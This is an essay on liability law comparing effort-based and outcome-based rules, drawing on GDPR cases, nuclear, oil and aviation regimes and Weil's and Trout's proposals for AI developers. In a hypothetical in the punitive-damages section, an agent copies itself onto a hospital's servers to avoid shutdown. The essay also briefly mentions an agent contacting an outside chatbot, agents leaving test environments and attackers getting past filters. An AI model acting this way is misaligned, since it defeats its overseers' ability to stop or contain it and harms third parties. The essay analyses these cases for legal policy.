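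The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a data breach does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of precautions. The court reasoned that the law aims to reduce the risk of breaches, not eliminate it, and that requiring companies to demonstrate adequate measures would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

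But the ruling helped victims in other ways. The court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), notes that victims' fear that their data will be misused can itself count as damage. The agency can't escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. It has to prove that its security was adequate, and the national court must examine what the measures achieved in practice, not just what the agency intended. Colson calls this an attenuated obligation of result. If two agencies have equally good security and suffer the same breach, the one that kept no records of its precautions is more likely to pay.

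The rule on fines was less settled. Deutsche Wohnen, a German company with about 163,000 homes, kept tenants' tax, health insurance and other data too long, in a system that it said did not allow deletion. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined it about €14.4 million and imposed 15 much smaller fines. The GDPR does not expressly require fault for a fine, so three governments and the Council of the EU argued that member states could allow fines without it.

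The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Under the GDPR, regulators must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, and none of the other factors it lists suggests that a blameless company can be fined. A regulator must therefore establish intent or negligence. This requirement is not very demanding, because the company's managers need not have known about the infringement, and the company need not have realised that it was breaking the GDPR if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was wrongful.

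The company's efforts also affected the size of the fine. In June 2026 a Berlin court confirmed the infringement (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026) but cut the fine to €900,000, about 6% of the original. According to Lauwereys's *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* (2026), the court gave the company credit for cooperating and working on a technical solution. Both sides could still appeal (MLex, *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m*, 2026).

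The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair practices. The FTC asks whether a company's data security was reasonable, and said in 2014 that a breach does not by itself show a violation. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. In 2015 a federal appeal court let the FTC's case against Wyndham proceed. It said the legal test weighs the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security, which is close to Hand's formula. The breaches still mattered as evidence, because the court thought that after the second one, at the latest, Wyndham should have realised that its security might fail the test.

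Data breach law is weaker evidence of drift than American product law, because the GDPR and the FTC required appropriate or reasonable security from the start. A breach has only ever been a reason to examine whether a company's security met that standard. The GDPR's rule on fines is a better example of drift, because its text could be read to allow an outcome test and judges rejected that reading.

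### Four regimes that require payment without fault

The table lists the main limits in force. The oil limit applies to offshore platforms and was set by a 2023 inflation adjustment. The airline limit is in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit based on five major currencies, and is worth about $200,000.

| Regime | What the victim must show | Limit on payment without fault | What carelessness changes |
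|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation, most US states | The injury arose from the job | Medical care and usually two thirds of wages, up to a state maximum | Normally nothing, unless the employer meant to cause the injury |
| Montreal Convention, international flights | An accident on board, or while boarding or leaving, caused death or bodily injury | 151,880 SDR per passenger | The airline owes the rest of the loss unless it proves that it was not negligent |
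| US Oil Pollution Act, offshore platforms | Oil from the platform caused the loss | All clean-up costs, plus about $168 million in damages | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety rule removes the limit |
| US Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plants | A release that the regulator declares extraordinary caused the loss | About $16 billion per accident | The limit stays |

Workers' compensation changed the basis of employers' liability from effort to results. In the nineteenth century, an injured worker had to prove the employer's negligence, and could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident. American states replaced that system between 1911 and 1948. A roofer who earns $1,200 a week and falls and breaks a leg now usually gets medical care and about $800 a week, even if the ladder was sound and the training excellent. In return, the roofer normally cannot sue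 the employer for negligence and gets nothing for pain.

This works less well for diseases. If a smoker develops lung cancer after working with dust for three employers, they don't have to prove fault, but the parties can still dispute whether smoking or dust from one of the jobs caused the cancer.

Air travel moved in the same direction. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline could avoid liability by proving it had taken all necessary measures. In 1966, airlines serving the United States gave up that defence for claims up to $75,000 per passenger, and the Montreal Convention of 1999 did the same with a higher limit. Suppose an accident costs a passenger 400,000 SDR. The airline owes 151,880 SDR however careful it was, unless the passenger contributed to the injury. It also owes the other 248,120 SDR unless it can prove it was not negligent, or that someone else's negligence was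 the only cause.

Passengers still have to show that there was an accident. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of a woman who went permanently deaf in one ear as her Air France flight descended to Los Angeles. Interpreting the same word in the older treaty, the Court held that an accident must be an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. The cabin pressure system had worked normally, so no accident had caused her deafness. A strict rule for AI would raise the same dispute whenever a chatbot worked as designed and a user came to harm.

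The best-known test of the Oil Pollution Act came in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The Act limited BP's liability for damages, apart from clean-up costs, to $75 million at the time. BP said it would not rely on the limit, and in 2014 a federal judge found that it had been grossly negligent. That finding also raised the maximum penalty under a separate law, the Clean Water Act, from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. The judge put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, so the maximum without gross negligence would have been

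3,190,000 × $1,100 ≈ $3.5 billion

and with it

3,190,000 × $4,300 ≈ $13.7 billion

BP settled with the federal government and five states over the Deepwater Horizon spill for about $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty. It was liable because the oil had escaped, but its carelessness greatly increased how much it could owe. The Oil Pollution Act's limit on liability also protects companies less than it seems to, because it doesn't apply when a violation of a federal safety rule caused the spill, and a spill large enough to exceed the limit is likely to involve such a violation.

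### Nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities would not build reactors without insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge. Many other countries make the operator alone liable. The American system has much the same effect, because the operator's insurance covers anyone who is liable.

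The American liability rule for nuclear accidents is less strict than its reputation. Operators can argue that they were not at fault unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission declined to do so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. About 2,000 people also sued over their health but lost, mainly because they could not show that they had received a harmful dose of radiation, which they would have had to show even under strict liability.

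Europe's Paris Convention divides the cost of a nuclear accident between industry and governments. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it provides for at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national cover and €300 million from member states jointly, or €1.5 billion in all. Japan makes nuclear operators strictly and exclusively liable, with no cap. Before the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, the operator, TEPCO, had to hold only ¥120 billion in financial security for the site. It has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times as much. The strict rule survived only because the state helped finance the payments.

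### When negligence law demands perfection

A rule can also move towards judging results while its wording still refers to care. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from the accident alone, as when an airliner disappears without a trace. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, notes that some economists regard the doctrine as strict liability under another name. He disagrees, because an airline can still avoid liability by showing that it was careful, and because courts have been less willing to draw the inference when small private planes crash.

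Grady finds real strict liability elsewhere in negligence law. Courts use Hand's formula to decide how good a precaution must be and how often to take it. An aircraft's cargo door does not need the strongest possible latch, and one inspection before each takeoff may be enough. But if the inspector forgets a required check, courts usually treat the lapse, which Grady calls a compliance error, as negligence, even though any reasonable person would forget once or twice in a career.

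Suppose an employee misses one required check every few years. Hiring a second person to catch these lapses would cost $200,000 a year and prevent $20,000 a year in expected harm. Under Hand's formula, the company can reasonably decline to hire the second person. But if a missed check injures someone, the company will probably have to pay.

In one of Grady's cases, a roller-coaster employee had to brake each car before a curve. He missed one, the car left the track, and the court held that the miss was negligence in itself. A surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient can't plead an innocent mistake either. But courts don't always demand perfection. A Colorado lawyer admitted his mistake after forgetting to file a client's claim in time, and the appeal court let a jury excuse him because lawyers need not be infallible. Courts also make allowances in emergencies.

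Studies that Grady cites estimated that a driver makes one error every two miles and has a collision every 61,000 miles, or about one collision for every 30,000 errors. Nobody can sue over harmless errors, so whether a driver pays for this kind of lapse depends largely on the result. Grady presents the general rule as a hypothesis with "a modest amount of evidence", but his examples show that an effort test can be nearly as strict as an outcome test.

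An AI developer's liability would depend heavily on whether a court compares its model with a device or a person. Suppose a filter stops 9,999 of 10,000 dangerous requests and lets one through. A court that sees the filter as an imperfect latch will ask whether a better one was worth the cost, while a court that sees it as an employee who missed one car will treat the single failure as negligence. Human lapses are easier to classify. If a company's own procedure requires staff to stop a training run as soon as an alarm sounds, and they let it continue for two hours, a claimant can point to a clear compliance error.

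### Which conditions AI harms meet

The regimes that require payment without fault tend to share five features. The harm is easy to recognise, one party is responsible, the cause is clear, the losses are small enough to insure, and the law limits what the responsible party must pay.

These features do not all matter equally. Data breaches are often easy to recognise and usually have one obvious defendant, but courts still judge the defendant's effort. A cap helps make a strict rule affordable, but Japan's nuclear law and American strict liability for manufacturing flaws have none. Strict rules seem to need clear causation more. Workers' compensation handles falls better than cancers, whose causes are harder to prove, and the residents near Three Mile Island lost because they could not prove causation.

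Strict liability also usually came with a bargain. Employers accepted it in return for workers giving up most lawsuits, and the nuclear industry accepted it in return for a cap on its liability. This suggests that politics matters as well as the nature of the harm, but comparing a handful of regimes can't separate their effects.

The table applies the five features to three kinds of AI harm.

| Feature | An agent deletes a clinic's records | A chatbot encourages a suicide | A model helps someone make a biological weapon |
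|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Yes | The death is, but the chatbot's role may not be | Yes, once there is an attack |
| One responsible party | Developer or the business using the agent | Often the company that runs the chatbot | Attacker, developer and anyone who modified the model |
| Clear cause | Usually, if logs survive | Often disputed | Often very hard to prove |
| Insurable size | Usually | Usually, for a single death | Only in part |
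| Workable cap | Yes | Yes, but victims' families may see little reason for one | Yes, but it could leave most losses unpaid |

Lawmakers can supply some of these features themselves by making the developer solely responsible, as many countries do with reactor operators, and by setting a cap. Defining the event is harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. An oil spill is visible, whereas bad advice from a chatbot may look like any other conversation.

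Causation is the most serious obstacle for catastrophic misuse. Suppose an attacker would have had a 2% chance of success without a model's help and had a 3% chance with it. If the attack succeeds, the probability that the help made the difference is

(0.03 − 0.02) / 0.03 ≈ 33%

American courts normally require a claimant to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's contribution, so the victims could lose even under strict liability. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to make the developer pay for a third of the loss, or for all of it whenever its model gave substantial help.

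An outcome test is therefore most likely to last when applied to accidents caused by AI agents, because logs can show what the agent did and a typical loss is insurable. It seems much less likely to last when applied to catastrophic misuse.

### Insurers as regulators

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes to create the missing conditions for catastrophes by copying nuclear law. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Each element has its own justification:

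- **Strict** liability puts the cost of the harm on developers, who can usually prevent it more cheaply than anyone else.

- **Exclusive** liability spares insurers from covering the same disaster under many companies' policies, which keeps premiums down and leaves more capacity for the developer.

- **Limited** liability makes insurance affordable. Bankruptcy limits what a developer can pay anyway, and Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to more care. A higher cap would mainly make developers do less.

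Developers would also have to buy insurance, partly to deal with the judgment-proof problem and partly to make over-optimistic companies pay for future losses now. Insurers could then act as private regulators by inspecting their customers and requiring safeguards. But an insured company might take less care because the insurer pays for the losses.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, restates the case for strict, limited and exclusive liability but mostly examines when insurers reduce harm. A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping customers win lawsuits. Clear, strict liability leaves less to argue about in court, which makes prevention a better investment than litigation.

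A new safeguard might cost a developer $5 million a year and prevent $10 million a year in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer's insurer saves $10 million in claims and has good reason to require it. Under negligence, a developer may not look careless for lacking a safeguard that no other developer uses, so requiring it saves the insurer little. An insurer that covers the whole industry could lose money by promoting the safeguard, because customers without it would start to look negligent. Trout concludes that under negligence such an insurer would help to "raise the floor, but not necessarily the bar".

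Nuclear insurance offers some evidence that insurers can judge the risk of rare accidents. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those that score badly. A 1981 analysis of premiums found that insurers expected about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated one every 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. But the insurers would pay only a small part of the cost of a major disaster, and their maximum cover has not grown much since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

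Insurers have done badly with dangers they had not considered. Before September 2001, they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout thinks insurers can price dangers they have recognised, even with great uncertainty. That is encouraging for insuring against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but less so for insuring against failures nobody has yet imagined.

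Trout does not expect the market to cover AI catastrophes by itself. Existing policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

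Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophic risks. They could not buy it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and would probably have to set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. Otherwise the government could force insurers to pool their money, as it did for nuclear power. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in such insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

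The $2 billion would cover only 2% of a $100 billion catastrophe. According to Trout, even the largest companies can't buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance in total. The developer, the government or the victims would have to bear the rest. Trout suggests that the government could cover uninsurable losses and charge developers for the risk.

Pricing each developer's risk would also be difficult. *Operational Agency* (2026) expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums that depend on specific safety practices. But it acknowledges that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures work best, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. Trout replies that crude premiums based on a company's size and type of business would still discourage excessive activity, and that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections.

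Those questionnaires and inspections are effort tests. Under a strict rule with compulsory insurance, a court would ask only whether the model caused the harm, but the developer's premium would depend on its precautions. An insurer, unlike most auditors, loses its own money directly if it approves useless precautions, so it has a stronger reason to find out which ones work. That incentive is limited to the losses the insurer covers, and a $2 billion policy would cover only a small part of the losses from the worst disasters.

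## What is lost and what is gained when effort is judged

A developer can take due care with every model it releases and still release too many. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) illustrates the problem using motorists. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, so they may take trips whose risk to pedestrians outweighs the benefit to themselves. Under strict liability, drivers pay for those accidents, so they stay at home unless the trip is worth the risk.

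### How many models to release

Suppose a developer could make five releases, earning $100 million, $80 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. Due care costs $10 million per release and leaves $45 million in expected harm to other people.

| Release | Earnings | Developer's gain under an effort test | Developer's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 | 45 |
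| Second | 80 | 70 | 25 |
| Third | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Fourth | 40 | 30 | −15 |
| Fifth | 20 | 10 | −35 |

Under the effort test, the developer gains from all five releases. Under strict liability, it stops after three. The last column subtracts both the care and the harm, so it also shows the effect on society as a whole. The fourth and fifth releases therefore make society worse off by 50.

The example assumes that the developer can pay for the harm, that courts judge care correctly and at no cost, that nobody minds risk for its own sake, and that victims cannot protect themselves. It also assumes that a release brings the public no benefit beyond what the developer earns.

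That last assumption is the most doubtful one for AI. A model may help scientists or teachers far more than they pay for it, and Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence relies on such benefits. If each release brings the public an extra benefit b, the last two releases together change society's position by

(b − 15) + (b − 35) = 2b − 50

If b is more than 25, society does better under the effort test. If b is 20, the developer should stop after four releases, but neither rule leads it to stop there. Nobody has measured b for AI models, and it surely varies between them. There may also be wider harms. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil points out that one company's progress can push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and that courts could not reasonably make the first company pay for the results.

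Too many releases are mainly a problem when the victims aren't customers. Customers who understand a product's risks take them into account and buy less of it, but people whose hospital or water supply is attacked with a model's help had no such choice.

Courts could in theory treat the number of releases as part of due care. Shavell doubts that they could judge levels of activity well, since they would have to decide how far people ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. A single AI release is easier to examine than a motorist's yearly mileage, and New York's original RAISE bill would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk. But to apply such a ban well, an official would have to know what the release was worth.

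American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the second condition, which could exclude AI models simply because many people use them.

### Uncompensated victims and undiscovered precautions

Under the effort test, the five releases cause an expected harm of 225, all borne by the victims, while the developer gains 250. Under strict liability, the expected harm is 135, and the developer gains 75 after paying for it. Shavell's comparison ignores who bears a loss, but this matters to victims because a patient who receives the wrong drug can't spread the loss the way a developer can, over millions of customers.

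An effort test also gives developers less reason to look for new precautions. Suppose a research project costing 60 would reduce the harm left after due care from 45 to 20 per release. Under strict liability, the developer would save 75 on the three releases it was already planning, and a fourth would become worthwhile. Under an effort test, the developer already owes nothing for that harm, so the research would save it nothing. If the project succeeds, courts may even start to expect the new precaution from everyone. Shavell argues more generally that firms neglect whatever the standard of care leaves out, and courts rarely ask how much a firm should have spent on safety research.

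The evidence on how liability affects research is mixed. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) reports that in his studies of American industry with Michael Moore, spending on product research rose with liability costs when those costs were low relative to sales, but fell when they were very high. Another study he cites linked limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. These studies measured how much liability cost, not whether courts had judged results or effort, and Viscusi concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. Still, they suggest that a strict rule with very large awards could discourage the research it is meant to encourage.

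### Paperwork in place of protection

A court that judges effort needs visible signs of it, and a company can often produce those signs more cheaply than actual protection. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened in American employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to prevent it, so employers created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these measures became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in court.

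Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined how judges' deference to employers' policies affected the outcome of cases. Trained law students coded a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded a judge as deferring to a policy if the judge treated it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without checking whether it worked or despite strong signs that it did not. In one case, an employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

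Judges deferred to employers' policies in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. For each policy a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate than when the judge had not examined it.

Krieger and colleagues could not tell whether deference caused the rulings or whether judges cited the policies to justify decisions they had already made. But the link held even among rulings on employers' requests to end a case without trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Judges also deferred more readily when they had to infer something hidden, such as an employer's intent, and the residual risk of an AI model is similarly hidden.

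These findings concern what judges accept. Krawiec (2003) reviewed the evidence on whether compliance programmes work in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. American sentencing guidelines promise companies lighter penalties if they have an effective compliance programme. Krawiec found only three large studies of the features those guidelines recommend, and none showed that the features deterred lawbreaking. In one study, companies with more of these features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. The researchers speculated that managers were using the programmes as cover. Companies already in trouble may also have been the quickest to adopt the features.

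According to Krawiec, the features of a good programme are easy to imitate, and courts struggle to tell an imitation from a real programme, especially after the event. This also hurts honest companies, which have to buy the same expensive features to avoid looking careless.

Some programmes did work. Krieger and colleagues report that employers promoted more women and minorities into management when they had agreed to numerical goals and had to answer for meeting them. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a measurable promise about how well its filter works, whereas promising to set up a safety committee is more like promising to set up a grievance office.

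### Punishment for writing down the risk

If a court judges how a company made a decision, a frank record of that decision can count against the company. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises two experiments in which Viscusi tested this, with 489 participants in the first and 206 in the second. Participants were eligible for jury service, and each read one version of a case about a company that had kept an old design for a car's electrical system. A safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants also read standard jury instructions, then said whether they would add punitive damages and how much.

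| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the government's road safety agency did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision (second experiment) | 89% | $3 million |
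| Analysis with an explanation of how such studies had improved other parts of the car (second experiment) | 76% | $1 million |

At $3 million per life, the safer design would have saved lives valued at $30 million and cost $40 million, so the company was not negligent under Hand's formula. Yet this version drew the largest awards. Viscusi suspects the jurors took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. Explaining the purpose of the analysis brought the median award back to $1 million, but that was no better for the company than doing no analysis.

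The participants answered a survey and did not deliberate. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the finding for the sake of argument but doubts that hindsight bias explains it, since every participant knew about the accident. Jurors may think it wrong to trade lives for money. Multinational Monitor (1999) reports that Exxon funded Viscusi to study the subject in 1998, while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award. This does not show that Exxon paid for these experiments.

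Viscusi's own figures complicate his best-known real case, because they support the jurors who told reporters that General Motors had valued life too lightly. In 1973 an engineer, valuing a life at $200,000, estimated that preventing all fuel fires would be worth only $2.20 per new car to the company. The lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59, and in 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Using the $7 million per life that economists had adopted by the time of the trial, Viscusi calculates that the change was worth about $77 per car.

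He also thinks such verdicts led car makers to stop analysing risks. After faulty General Motors ignition switches led to at least 13 deaths, the company commissioned an investigation, and the 315-page report mentioned no systematic safety study. The company had also told staff to avoid the word "defect". This fits his view, but a company can have other reasons to avoid bad news. An AI developer that publishes a frank risk report similarly risks being punished for it.

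Under a strict rule that only compensated victims, the company's memo would not matter. Viscusi proposes a narrower remedy, under which only the company could introduce its analysis in court if it had used the government's method and value of life and the safety feature had failed the test. If the feature passed and the company still left it out, the analysis would have no protection. This remedy would be hard to apply to AI because there is no official method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

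### What judging effort makes possible

It seems unfair to blame a developer when attackers get past its filter with a method that no researcher had imagined. That is a strong argument against fines and other punishments, which express blame. The EU's highest court likewise refused to allow fines for privacy violations unless the violator was at fault.

The argument that the developer could not have known about the method is weaker against compensation, because the victims could not have known about it either and did not profit from the model. Shavell cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who explained strict liability by "nonreciprocal" risks, which one side imposes on another without facing a similar risk in return. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, but a town whose power grid an attacker destroys with a developer's model posed no similar risk to the developer, so on this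 view fairness favours the town.

Effort tests can also show a developer what to do before anyone is hurt. Under strict liability, a developer knows only that it will have to pay for harm, which is enough if it knows how to prevent that harm. A small developer with no biologists may do better with an instruction to run a particular test. Large and unpredictable awards give even big companies little guidance, and Viscusi counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million in American courts by 2008. However, the clearest standards are often the easiest to satisfy on paper. A list of required documents shows a developer exactly what to produce, whereas "reasonable care" is vague but hard to fake.

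The strongest case for judging effort concerns disasters that no company could pay for. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people, an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant cannot pay the damages it owes. After a still worse disaster, there might be no working court and nobody left to sue. An inspector can demand a better filter before anyone is harmed, while the company is still solvent. The inspector also does not have to prove that a model caused a particular attack, whereas victims who sue must prove this even under strict liability and could lose because they cannot.

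Near misses are useful for the same reason. Drivers' errors vastly outnumber their collisions, as Grady noted, so a rule that applies only after a collision misses nearly all the evidence. OpenAI's delay in stopping the agent that contacted an outside chatbot was worth knowing about, even though nobody appears to have suffered a loss they could sue over. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to learn from such an event but not to tell its competitors about it, so a reporting duty can spread the lesson. California's legislators gave up part of this benefit when they limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

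### Weil's punitive damages

Some proposals try to keep these advantages without giving up on results. In 2024 Ramakrishnan and two co-authors described tort law as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risk that developers impose on others. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse, to make liability work for disasters too large to compensate. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

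In a simplified version, an agent copies itself onto a hospital's servers to avoid being shut down, and does $50 million of damage. Before release, there was a 10% chance of an accident like this and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the same fault would cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster was

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

The developer could never pay for the disaster itself, so the court collects this amount through the smaller accident. Since that accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the punitive damages are

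$100 million / 0.10 = $1 billion

on top of the $50 million. The developer then has a reason to prevent the disaster even though the disaster would bankrupt it, and victims do not have to prove carelessness.

A court would still have to examine the developer's precautions, because Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective measures against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The court would need to know which measures were available and what each would have done, which is much of the evidence in a negligence suit. Weil acknowledges that without this condition, a developer could train its agents to avoid small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

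The sum also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. Juries might not follow the formula either. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found mock jurors unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. Lawmakers would also have to loosen the present limits on punitive damages. Some disasters may come without a smaller accident first, and Weil agrees that liability has trouble with those.

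### Making the developer prove its care

A reversed burden of proof, as in Colson's attenuated obligation of result, gives the harm more weight but still lets a developer escape liability by proving it took care. American harassment law shows how such a rule can weaken. In 1998 the Supreme Court made employers liable for a hostile environment created by a supervisor, even one they did not know about. But if the supervisor had taken no formal step against the employee, such as dismissal, the employer could escape liability by proving both that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid the harm. Krawiec reports that some lower courts then accepted a written policy and a complaint procedure as sufficient proof of reasonable care. Employers could thus escape liability even for severe and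 repeated harassment.

The employer had the burden of proof but could meet it with a standard set of documents. To avoid this with AI, a court could require proof that a safeguard worked, such as an outside test of the released model. The developer's effort would still decide the case, but the evidence of that effort would have to include some results.

### Scoring developers' forecasts

A regulator could also judge developers by how well they predict their own models' failures. Suppose each developer must state the chance that outside testers will get past its filter within 90 days. The regulator then charges a penalty in proportion to

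(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the testers succeed and 0 if they fail. Weather forecasters use this measure, called the Brier score. A developer that privately believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if it says so, and about 0.27 if it claims 5%. Honesty is therefore the cheaper choice, and the developer gains by finding out how good its filter really is.

Scoring developers' forecasts fails for catastrophes, the events that matter most. If a developer believes the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 but reports zero, its expected squared-error penalty rises by only 0.001², or one millionth. Forecasts of frequent events, such as broken filters or agents leaving their test environments, are much easier to score.

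Even when forecasts can be usefully scored, the regulator would have to look at effort, because a developer could make an optimistic forecast come true by limiting the testers' time, access or reward, as it could with a bounty. A good score also doesn't show that a system is safe, since a developer with a poor filter can earn one by correctly predicting a 30% chance of failure. Somebody still has to decide whether 30% is acceptable and which safeguards to require if it is not. For catastrophes, where the score provides almost no information, the regulator could only examine how carefully the developer had made its forecast.
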